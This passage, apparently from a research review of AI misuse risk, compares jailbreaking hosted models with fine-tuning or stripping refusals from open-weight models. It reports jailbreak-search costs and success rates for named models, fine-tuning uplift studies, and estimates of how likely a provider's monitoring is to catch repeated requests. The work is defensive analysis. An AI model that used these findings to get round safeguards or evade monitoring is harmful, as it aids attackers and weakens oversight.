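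Training on chemistry textbooks, however, gave little or no benefit. The textbooks covered school and undergraduate material, so they may have lacked the practical detail that the tasks required. They were also in plain text rather than questions and answers. Another explanation is that the open model already knew most of the relevant chemistry, and training on the strong model's answers taught it to select and organise that knowledge, which would be elicitation rather than a new ability.

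The experiments can't settle how much of each took place, because nobody knows which facts Llama had learned in pretraining. They do show that fine-tuning let a model do more than it could after its refusals were removed, which is what matters in practice to an attacker, whatever the mechanism.

The strong model's safeguards still cut the gain by about a third by restricting an attacker to harmless answers. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 50.9% of the gap when Kaunismaa and colleagues trained it on harmful chemistry answers instead of harmless ones. The study also measured only the quality of written instructions, and following them in a laboratory would require equipment, materials and practical skill.

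### Models that never read the hazardous text

O'Brien and colleagues came closer to testing whether fine-tuning can teach new abilities, because some of their models had never seen most of the relevant material. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and removed documents related to biological threats from the training text of some. Their strictest filter discarded 8 to 9% of the documents, including many harmless ones. Their more selective filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

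They measured the result with the biology questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, but a model could score 46% on these just by choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model judged each possible answer without seeing the others. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on general knowledge and common sense didn't fall.

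O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens. Earlier defences, added after pretraining, had generally failed within a few hundred steps. Qi and colleagues needed only six updates to undo most of a Llama 2 model's refusals. The two experiments used different models and training data, but a gap that large fits the idea that fine-tuning restores a suppressed ability much faster than it teaches a missing one.

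A second experiment supports the same idea more clearly. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, training that disrupts how a model processes harmful material, to an unfiltered model. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to biological threats, and the model's dangerous knowledge soon came back. The encyclopedia text could hardly have taught it that knowledge, so the knowledge must have survived the circuit breaking. The filtered models did not improve on the biology questions after the same training.

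### How much protection does missing knowledge give?

Ten thousand fine-tuning steps is a lot for a research experiment but not for a serious attacker. Each attack took O'Brien and colleagues about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would use very little of the seven-figure budget that Wallace and colleagues imagined. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands.

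O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good training data may be the real obstacle. The datasets and tests for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy reportedly cost over $200,000, though they are only a harmless stand-in. Data for an actual weapon might be harder to assemble, since it would take experts willing to help. But O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how good the data would have to be, and Casper and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, call it unclear whether data is a meaningful bottleneck. Kaunismaa and colleagues' study adds to the doubt, because an available model wrote useful training data in answer to harmless questions.

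Putting the missing information in the prompt was much easier than training it into the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from doing so, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

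It's unclear how much this helps an attacker. Someone who can give a model the right paper already has it, and O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person with a search tool could often use the paper without the model's help. This argument is stronger for a single fact than for a long project. In the experiment, the answer to each question was in a short passage, whereas real work involves finding the right sources, noticing when they conflict, and adapting a method that doesn't quite fit. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models. As far as they knew, nobody had tested this in large models.

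The ability to use supplied documents could even be an advantage in a model hosted by its developer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave dangerous knowledge out of the weights and give only trusted users access to documents that contain it.

### Why filtering seemed not to work in gpt-oss

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss knew about biology by filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data and roughly halving the amount taken from several biology datasets. To see whether this had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in the same way. After the same training to reduce refusals, the two models performed about equally well on biology.

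This doesn't contradict the results in *Deep Ignorance*. Halving the training data on a subject still leaves a model some to learn from, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document and preferred to delete too much rather than miss any. The comparison with o4-mini also mainly tests the halving of the biology datasets, and other differences between the two models may have affected their scores. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but may depend on how developers do it, and note that developers rarely publish enough detail to compare their methods.

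Filtering also seems to work better against some harms than others. O'Brien and colleagues examined another team's models, which had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better than unfiltered models. They suspect that a model needs precise facts found in few documents to explain a laboratory method, whereas it can learn to be abusive or to comply with a bad request from almost anything.

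The researchers' own models are a limited guide to current ones. They were small, had no training in following instructions, and performed worse than other open models of the same size. A larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from related science, or learn it faster when an attacker supplies it. The researchers could also have missed stronger attacks.

### When fine-tuning beats a helpful-only model

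Fine-tuning is most likely to push a model beyond its helpful-only baseline when the attacker has better training material than the model can already produce. Llama 3.3 70B was far behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet at chemistry, and training on Claude's answers closed part of the gap. gpt-oss was much closer to o3 in cybersecurity, and training on solutions from a predecessor of o3 did not help it. The kind of task probably mattered too, because a model can learn chemistry from written answers more easily than it can learn from them how to manage its time over a long attack.

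If a developer has kept a subject out of pretraining, the helpful-only model has a gap in its knowledge. Fine-tuning can then add more, but it has to teach the model the subject, which *Deep Ignorance* suggests takes far more training than removing refusals. An attacker who already has documents on the subject may do better to put them in the prompt than to fine-tune on them.

A claim that fine-tuning added a dangerous ability is only as reliable as its comparison with the helpful-only model, which needs the same browser, the same number of attempts and a serious effort to find good prompts. The gpt-oss study came closest to meeting that standard. Most of the improvement it found in biology came from ending refusals and using a browser. In cybersecurity, neither made much difference, and there was hardly any improvement overall.

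## Which route gives an attacker more help?

Most of the evidence so far compares different versions of one model, but few attackers have to choose between jailbreaking a model and fine-tuning the same one. The companies with the most capable models usually keep the weights private, so an attacker has to work mainly through prompts. Anyone can strip the refusals from an open-weight model, but the best of these are some months behind the most capable private models. An attacker therefore often has to choose between a stronger model that may still refuse, or answer worse under a jailbreak, and a weaker one that answers everything.

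### How far behind are open-weight models?

Edwards and Emberson (2026) at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many measurements of a model's ability into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

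The lag seems somewhat longer in cybersecurity. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

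AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October on a cyber version of the index. These figures suggest that the lag hasn't closed, but they don't show that it has grown, because the two organisations used different tests.

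The lag also depends on the task. GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws but trailed both at exploiting them, according to Z.ai's own figures, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The newsletter Interconnects criticizes the standard comparisons for running every model in a simple set-up, without the coding software that the models were trained to use.

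### A stronger model or a more willing one?

In the earlier invented example, a closed model answered 90% of requests under a jailbreak and got 74% of those right. Suppose an attacker could instead use a weaker open model, with its refusals removed, that answers every request and gets 69% right.

| Option (invented figures) | Share answered | Accuracy on those answered | Useful score |
|---|---|---|---|
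| Closed model, jailbroken | 90% | 74% | 66.6% |
| Weaker open model, refusals removed | 100% | 69% | 69% |
| Closed model, jailbroken, with retries until it answers | 100% | 74% | 74% |

The weaker model scores slightly higher because it never refuses. But the jailbroken model would score higher if it answered more than about 93% of requests, or if the attacker kept rewording the refused ones until it answered. An attacker can see a refusal and try again, but may not notice a wrong answer. Refusals therefore hinder a patient attacker less than the useful score suggests, unless the company hosting the model notices the repeated attempts.

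Test results suggest that a jailbreak can remove about as much ability as four months of progress adds. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 trails Claude Opus 4.6 by 8 points and about four months, which is also the average gap between open and closed models. Sonnet 4.5 can therefore stand in for an open model that lost no ability when its refusals were removed. On the science tests that Zhu and colleagues used, Sonnet 4.5 averaged 70.2% without a jailbreak. Opus 4.6 averaged 68.8% under their jailbreaks, or 76.5% at maximum thinking effort.

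On these numbers, the weaker model gives an attacker slightly more help than the closed model, Opus 4.6, does when it runs normally, but clearly less than Opus 4.6 does with extra thinking time. The comparison is rough because only Opus 4.6 got the extra time. An attacker who had one of the jailbreaks that reduce performance least would also do better with Opus 4.6.

### Small losses over many steps

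A small difference in accuracy matters more in a task with many steps. If every step has to succeed, and each has the same chance of success, then

**chance of finishing = (chance of success at one step)^(number of steps)**

A model that gets each step right 98% of the time would finish a ten-step task 82% of the time. At 95% per step it would finish only 60% of the time, so a 3-point difference per step becomes a 22-point difference overall. This favours the stronger model, unless the jailbreak lowers its accuracy enough to cancel that advantage.

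The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody retries a failed one. Retries can remove most of the difference. If the attacker notices every failure and gets a second attempt at each step, the two chances of finishing rise to 99.6% and 97.5%. Failures are often obvious in software, because a program either runs or crashes, but a mistake in laboratory work may not show up until days later, if at all.

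Steps aren't independent if one misunderstanding causes several failures. In the extreme case, a model either completes every step or fails every step. The 95% model would then finish 95% of the time, however many steps the task had.

Real tasks can also have one step that is much harder than the rest. An attack on one of AISI's simulated networks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. That looks more like an obstacle the model couldn't get past than an accumulation of random slips. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. Either way, the formula would poorly predict how often the model finishes.

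Open models are also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, cost $0.28. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts would help only with steps the model sometimes gets right.

An attacker can also use different models for different parts of a project. A closed model may help with the harmless parts without a jailbreak, so the attacker needs a jailbreak or an altered open model only for the rest. Kaunismaa and colleagues' work on harmless chemistry answers relied on a similar division.

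### Fraud and cybercrime

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, February 2026), a study from AISI, tested 14 models, including ordinary closed models and open models without refusals. The researchers asked the models for help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive. Each test was a fixed series of 12 requests that followed the crime from planning to expansion. One version of the series stated the criminal purpose and the other gave an innocent one. The researchers ran the tests without a jailbreak, with a publicly available jailbreak and with one of their own.

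An automated grader scored the answers from 1 to 6 on two measures. "Actionability" measured how close the answer came to material a criminal could use immediately, and "information access" measured how far it went beyond what a web search would provide. The table shows the difference in scores between each factor's most and least helpful settings.

| What varied | Effect on actionability | Effect on information access |
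|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.82 | 2.98 |
| Stated purpose, criminal or innocent | 2.86 | 3.00 |
| Type of fraud | 1.92 | 1.01 |
| Criminal's skill and organisation | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Jailbreak | 0.03 | 0.04 |

These effects are in log-odds. In ordinary odds, the odds of a higher actionability score were about 124 times greater with the most helpful model than with the least helpful, but only about 3% greater with the most helpful jailbreak setting than with the least helpful. Comparing 14 models but only three jailbreak settings would tend to make the range across models wider, but not by this much.

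The study tested only simple jailbreaks in the system prompt, and Mai and colleagues expect more sophisticated ones to work better. The innocent purpose, which also counts as a jailbreak in the broad sense used here, raised information scores by 1.20 points on average and affected them as much as the choice of model did. The study therefore shows that these particular system prompts mattered little, not that prompts in general do.

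Two of the models were open-weight models that other people had fine-tuned to remove refusals. One of these, a version of Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters, was far less capable than most of the other models, but it had the highest predicted actionability score (3.26) when the requests gave an innocent purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest (1.45). The two altered models gave answers that were ready to use or better 22.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% for all models overall. Whether a model complies seems to matter more than how capable it is when the task is writing a scammer's messages.

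The advantage was smaller for information, where the unaltered Mistral Medium scored 3.11 and the altered Llama scored 2.85. Mai and colleagues did not test the original versions of the two altered models, so we can't tell from their results how much of the extra help came from removing refusals. Some of it may come from differences between the developers' models.

Most answers gave little practical help. On actionability, 88.5% were refusals, failures or generic information. On information access, 67.5% were no better than basic search results, but about a third were better. The conclusion that models offer criminals "minimal" help is therefore better supported for ready-made material than for information. The baseline was also an expert judgement of what a web search would find, and nobody was asked to attempt the same invented crimes using only a search engine.

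### When neither route is needed

Some open models comply with dangerous requests as released, so attackers have little need to jailbreak them or remove their refusals. SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology that could be used for good or harm. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, drawing on a TechCrunch report, says the model refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish testing it on hacking.

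"None" applies to SaferAI's tasks, not to every dangerous request. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than comparable US models, which implies that it blocked some. CAISI also found the model potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, though anyone running it on their own hardware can get around its safeguards.

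Newer open models behave similarly. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on tasks that included writing exploits and proofs of concept, which are programs that demonstrate a security flaw. Five of the seven closed models refused every such request. Of the three open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five requests, MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten and GLM-5.3 refused none. The Decoder reported that a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations.

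Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so their choice of tests deserves some caution. But *CyberDualEval* found a similar difference in refusals.

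If a model already answers nearly everything, removing its refusals would barely change its useful score, and a jailbreak could only lower the quality of its answers. Capability training could still make it more dangerous.

An open model can be useful to an attacker without matching the best closed models. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A stronger model might do this faster or more cheaply, but an attacker who needs only one working exploit has little reason to try to get around a closed model's safeguards. The closed model's advantage matters most for tasks that the open one can't do.

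High refusal rates in closed models also hinder defenders, and the rates aren't always higher for riskier requests. In *CyberDualEval*, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the lower-risk requests for proofs of concept but only 75.8% of the higher-risk ones. People who defend networks need to write proofs of concept too, and the refusals give them a reason to use an open model instead.

### Measuring against what is already available

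If an attacker can already download a capable model that doesn't refuse, one more way to misuse a model may add little. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) similarly argues that open models should be judged by their marginal risk beyond closed models, search engines and other existing tools.

The same attack can have a large marginal risk or none, depending on what it is compared with. The jailbreak in the invented example raises the closed model's useful score by 62.6 points over its unmodified version. But if the open model that scores 69% is already available, the jailbreak adds nothing for an attacker who asks each question once. A few months earlier, before that open model came out, the jailbreak might have been the best option.

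Developers of open models make similar comparisons, as Wallace and colleagues did for gpt-oss. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the effect of Beam, another open model, as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. Its biology tests compare Beam with 12 other open models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

The main objection is that small additions accumulate. Suppose ten developers, one after another, each release a model that scores 3 points higher on a dangerous task than the best model available. Each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but together they have raised the best score by 30 points. The baseline keeps rising because it includes earlier releases, which may have passed the same test.

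Many releases could together be harmful even if, as a developer might argue, holding back any one model may achieve little because rivals would release theirs anyway. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as a person with only a search engine, as well as with last month's models would show how much has changed over the whole series of releases.

The timing of a release matters even when someone else would eventually have provided the same ability. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed systems to find and fix weaknesses. A release that shortens the lag by two months gives defenders two months less to prepare. A jailbreak that works on a new closed model could eliminate the lag, at least for attackers who know about it.

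Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Whether open models help attackers or defenders more probably depends on the field, since a software company can repair a flaw much faster than a country can develop a vaccine.

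### Do the models help people?

Benchmarks measure a model's answers, but misuse requires a person who can act on them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 novices in a laboratory. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

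These percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with a language model to 6 points better, so language models could have nearly doubled the completion rate without a detectable difference in the trial. The result is evidence against the idea that a 2025 model could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter if many people tried.

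The trial's implications for jailbreaks depend on the safeguards its models had. If the models could refuse or withhold details, participants might have got more help without those safeguards. If the models answered freely, the result is better evidence of the limits of written advice, and neither a jailbreak nor refusal removal would have made much difference. The completion rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

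The trial's models are also more than a year old, and no comparable laboratory result with 2026 models seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a paper on biology assistants, cites another study of novices, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), but its biology tasks were done on a computer. Such tasks can show whether a model helps someone find and interpret information, but not whether that person could keep cells alive or notice a contaminated sample.

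Hong and colleagues compared language models with the internet, so their trial can't show whether a jailbroken model helps people more than a fine-tuned one. It isn't clear whether anyone has run a trial that could. Such a trial would need at least three groups: one with only the internet, one with a jailbroken closed model, and one with an open model whose refusals had been removed. All of them would work on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. The trial would also need far more people than the 153 in Hong's if a similarly small share finished. The result would depend partly on how often participants noticed that a model was wrong, which testing the model alone can't measure.

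## How do access, detection and reversal differ between the two?

An attacker has to get access to a model, pay for it and avoid being caught. How hard that is depends mostly on who runs the model. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can watch how customers use it, block requests and withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this with a copy that someone has downloaded.

### Four routes compared

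In the table, "provider" means the company that hosts the model, if there is one.

| Situation | Skill and money | What the provider can see | Does a fix reach the attacker? | Must the attacker repeat the bypass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a hosted model | Very little to copy a working jailbreak; from under $100 to over $14,000 to search for a new one | The account, the requests and the answers | Yes, once the provider makes one | Yes, in every conversation |
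| Fine-tuning through a company's service | Training data, a fee and an eligible account | All of the above, plus the training data and the finished model | Yes, because the provider can block or retire the model | No |
| Altering downloaded weights | Some technical skill, and hardware whose cost rises with the size of the model | Nothing | No | No |
| Using a version someone else altered | Enough to download and run a model | Nothing, unless a company hosts the altered version | No, unless a host withdraws it | No |

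The costs of altering weights in the table are for removing refusals. Capability training can cost far more.

Downloading a model that someone else has already altered often takes the least effort. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A small model runs on an ordinary computer. To use the largest, an attacker would have to rent hardware or find someone who hosts an altered version. The host could read the requests, but a host who advertises an unrestricted model has little reason to act on them.

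Users of an altered model also have to trust a stranger's work. The training may have damaged the model's abilities or added a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Casper and colleagues warn that this is more likely when a model has passed through many hands.

Repeating a jailbreak takes little effort, since software can add it to every request automatically. But each repetition gives the provider another chance to notice. If the provider has the same chance of noticing each request, then

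**chance of being noticed = 1 − (1 − chance per request)^(number of requests)**

If each request independently had a 1% chance of being noticed, a figure chosen only for illustration, an attacker who sent 100 requests would have a 63% chance of being noticed at least once. Real requests aren't independent, because a jailbreak that gets past the monitoring once will probably get past it again. The provider may then see nothing for weeks and discover the whole series at once. Someone running a downloaded model can send any number of requests without the developer seeing any of them.

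### What it costs to find a jailbreak

The AI Security Leaderboard, which Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI published in July 2026, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than 75% of requests in an area. They used random and expert-guided combinations of techniques from a set of 67 simple ones, taken mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The set allows more than 100 million combinations, and one experienced tester chose all the expert-guided ones.

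Each combination was first tested on eight requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. If it worked on at least half the requests in an area, it was tested on 24 new ones in that area. Combinations that passed this second round were tested on all 72 requests that Timm and colleagues had written for the area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
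|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

About 6% of the random combinations worked on Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. Someone with the expert's experience would probably succeed on the first or second attempt.

The dollar figures are the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found, and they apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find and confirm a single jailbreak for a chosen area. Outside biology, this was still only $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini.

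*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the announcement of the results, overstates one of them by claiming that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every area. A jailbreak had to work in only one area to count, and neither search found any that met the threshold for Grok in biology.

The tests also measured only whether answers were specific and relevant, not whether they were correct. Timm and colleagues reply that the loss of accuracy from jailbreaks disappears as models improve. They cite Zhu and colleagues, but that study found that the loss shrank and did not disappear.

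### Why "none found" is a lower bound

A search that finds nothing can still put a limit on how common working jailbreaks are. If a share *p* of all combinations worked, the chance of 1,000 random ones all failing would be (1 − *p*)^1000. Setting that chance at 5% gives

**(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003**

Timm and colleagues could therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about three combinations in 1,000 worked on Claude or GPT. An attacker drawing from the same pool would have to try at least 333 on average before finding one that worked, and the figure of about $14,000 is the cost of testing that many. The true cost could be much higher, and if no combination in the pool works, this kind of search would fail however much the attacker spent.

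The figure applies only to this kind of search. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. These attacks cost more to run but can succeed against well-defended models when fixed prompts fail. An attacker might also get a working jailbreak from someone else for free.

The figure also can't be used to rank the models for which the search found nothing. It is the same for Claude, GPT, and, in biology, Grok and Gemini. Biology was the only area where random search found no universal jailbreak for either Grok or Gemini.

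The biology result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the automated grader missed many successful jailbreaks. When people checked 600 responses, they found that it had missed 23.6% of successes overall and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of successes for every jailbreak, even one that worked on every biology request would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't have been that evenly spread, since the expert's combinations had produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. Still, a jailbreak that worked on most biology requests could easily have scored below the threshold.

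Claude and GPT's resistance to common, fixed attacks seems real and probably isn't explained by the grader's mistakes. The human check included 200 responses from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second look the reviewers found no successful jailbreaks among them. Timm and colleagues also ran the first round on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning effort, which generally makes a model easier to jailbreak than high effort does.

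### How quickly can a provider fix a jailbreak?

Hosted models can become much harder to jailbreak in a short time. Davies reported that the time the UK AI Security Institute needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, though the institute still broke every system it tested. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

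A newer model isn't always safer. F5 Labs, part of a company that sells security products, gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 70.28 and its successor, Grok 4.5, only 45.20, the lowest on its list in August 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 98.01. A later table in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts Grok 4.7 third, at 93.31. If the scores are comparable, xAI closed most of the gap with Claude Fable 5 within a few releases, and the low price of breaking Grok 4.5 may be a poor guide to xAI's current model.

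But a provider has to know about a jailbreak and decide to act on it. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, says in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen when his organisation reports a jailbreak, but they dispute how serious it is, set their own timetable and don't promise to fix it. Outside researchers may not report a jailbreak because testing for harmful answers can break the developer's terms of use.

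Even a quick fix stops only future answers. An attacker keeps any instructions the model has already given, whether they were obtained through a jailbreak or fine-tuning.

### Who still sells fine-tuning of strong models?

Fine-tuning through a company's service was once a very cheap way to remove a hosted model's refusals. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) described an experiment in which this cost $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The model then helped with many kinds of harmful request that the researchers had not trained it on, which suggested that the training had removed its safeguards rather than taught it each task.

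OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. On May 7, 2026, it barred organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting. On July 2, it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will lose the ability to train models. The models on offer were already old. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* listed only models from the GPT-4.1 family, first released in April 2025, for that kind of training.

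Customers can keep using models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the base models, which for GPT-4.1 will happen on January 14, 2027. A customer who had removed GPT-4.1's refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service would lose the altered model on that date, even if OpenAI had never detected the change.

Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for its own customers, offers somewhat newer models for training. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists GPT-5 as available by invitation only and the smaller o4-mini as generally available. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and OpenAI will withdraw it from its own service in December 2026. Microsoft has also kept some older models trainable for longer than OpenAI has. davevoutila (2026), a Microsoft employee, announced in *Fine-tune gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini only on Microsoft Foundry* that current customers could continue training both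 models.

In May 2026, Microsoft also let customers fine-tune open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller gpt-oss model. An attacker gains little by altering these where Microsoft can monitor the work, since anyone can download them and alter them in private. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft lets the general public fine-tune OpenAI's strongest models. Other developers may have looser rules.

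Microsoft and OpenAI both check for misuse at more than one stage. Microsoft screens the training data and rejects the fine-tuning job if it finds content above a set level of harm, then tests the finished model before the customer can use it. By default, Microsoft also runs content filters on nearly all the OpenAI models it hosts. OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories of harm, including hate, self-harm and violence, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail.

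OpenAI's categories suit ordinary misbehaviour better than specialised misuse. None specifically covers biological weapons or cyber attacks, so both would have to fall under a broad category for illegal activity. The checks can also miss a deliberate attack because the training data and the finished model can both look harmless, as *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) points out. But this is still the most closely watched of the four routes, because an attacker has to get past several checks and leaves the provider with a copy of the evidence.

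### What recorded misuse shows

In November 2025, Anthropic reported the best-known case of a state deceiving a hosted model. It said that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believed the Chinese government was sponsoring, had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The operators misled Claude in their prompts about who they were and what the work was for, and did not need to change its weights. Anthropic noticed the activity and banned the accounts, but a few of the intrusions had already succeeded. Timm and colleagues cite the case as evidence that states already use models to carry out attacks.

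The case shows that a provider can discover misuse and cut off the people behind it, which it could not have done if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines. It also shows that jailbreaks attract capable attackers, since a group with a state's resources chose a closed model when it could presumably have altered an open one.

Misuse of altered weights is best documented for images. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. For language models, they cite research that found versions trained specifically for malicious tasks. Finding such a model shows that someone built it for misuse, but not how many people used it or whether it helped them. Many people who download a model without refusals may have harmless uses for it, such as writing violent fiction or testing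 their own company's security.

We can't tell from these records which route causes more harm. A provider sees only its own service, so an attacker who plans with one company's model, writes code with another's and does the most incriminating work on a private machine will look like a much smaller threat in each company's logs. Providers also miss some misuse and choose which cases to publish.

Misuse of a downloaded model leaves no such logs. It usually becomes known only when someone investigates a crime, seizes a computer or finds the altered model online. Some cases involving hosted models become known this way too. Timm and colleagues mention a bombing in Las Vegas, a lawsuit over mass shootings in Florida and a study of how the terrorist group Boko Haram uses AI. But such investigations may take months or years, and they cover only attacks that people noticed. A count of known cases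 would therefore understate the importance of altered open models by an unknown amount.

### Is fine-tuning always the graver risk?

The risks that a model will be changed permanently and that its developer may never see the result are serious, but they come from someone having the weights rather than from fine-tuning itself. They therefore don't show that fine-tuning is a graver risk than jailbreaking. Someone who jailbreaks an open-weight model on a private machine is just as hard to detect or stop as someone who fine-tunes it. On a hosted model, fine-tuning leaves more evidence than sending prompts alone.

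OpenAI's releases show that a developer has more control over a model when it keeps the only copy. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from one website, according to Casper and colleagues. Nobody can recall those copies, and a safer version would reach only the people who chose to install it.

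Jailbreaks are arguably the graver risk because they give access to more capable models and are easier to use. The best closed models are still some months ahead of the best open ones, and outsiders can usually misuse the closed ones only by jailbreaking them. A jailbreak needs no hardware or training data. Once someone publishes one that works, anyone with an account can try it the same day, including people who couldn't alter a model themselves.

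This advantage doesn't last. If a provider takes two weeks to fix a jailbreak, the attacker has a leading model for only that long. If an open model reaches the same level four months later and someone removes its refusals, attackers can use that ability for as long as they keep the files. Lasting access matters more for some abilities than for others. An old model's skill at breaking into software should become less useful as companies repair the flaws it can exploit, but its information about a pathogen could stay useful for decades.

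The risk also depends on the attacker's situation. Someone who acts on impulse and needs one answer will probably try whatever chatbot is already on their phone. A group that expects to work for a year and fears discovery has much more reason to run an altered model in private, even if it is weaker. Fine-tuning is the greater risk when secrecy and lasting access matter most to the attacker and an open model is already good enough for the task. If the task needs an ability that only the newest closed models have, a jailbreak is more dangerous for as long as it works.

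## How should safety evaluations test and report jailbroken and fine-tuned versions?

Someone with only chat access and someone with a copy of the weights can get different things out of the same model, so a single score can't describe the risk from both. Evaluators need to test several versions of the model and report the results for each separately.

### Seven versions to test

| Version | Question it answers | Decision it informs |
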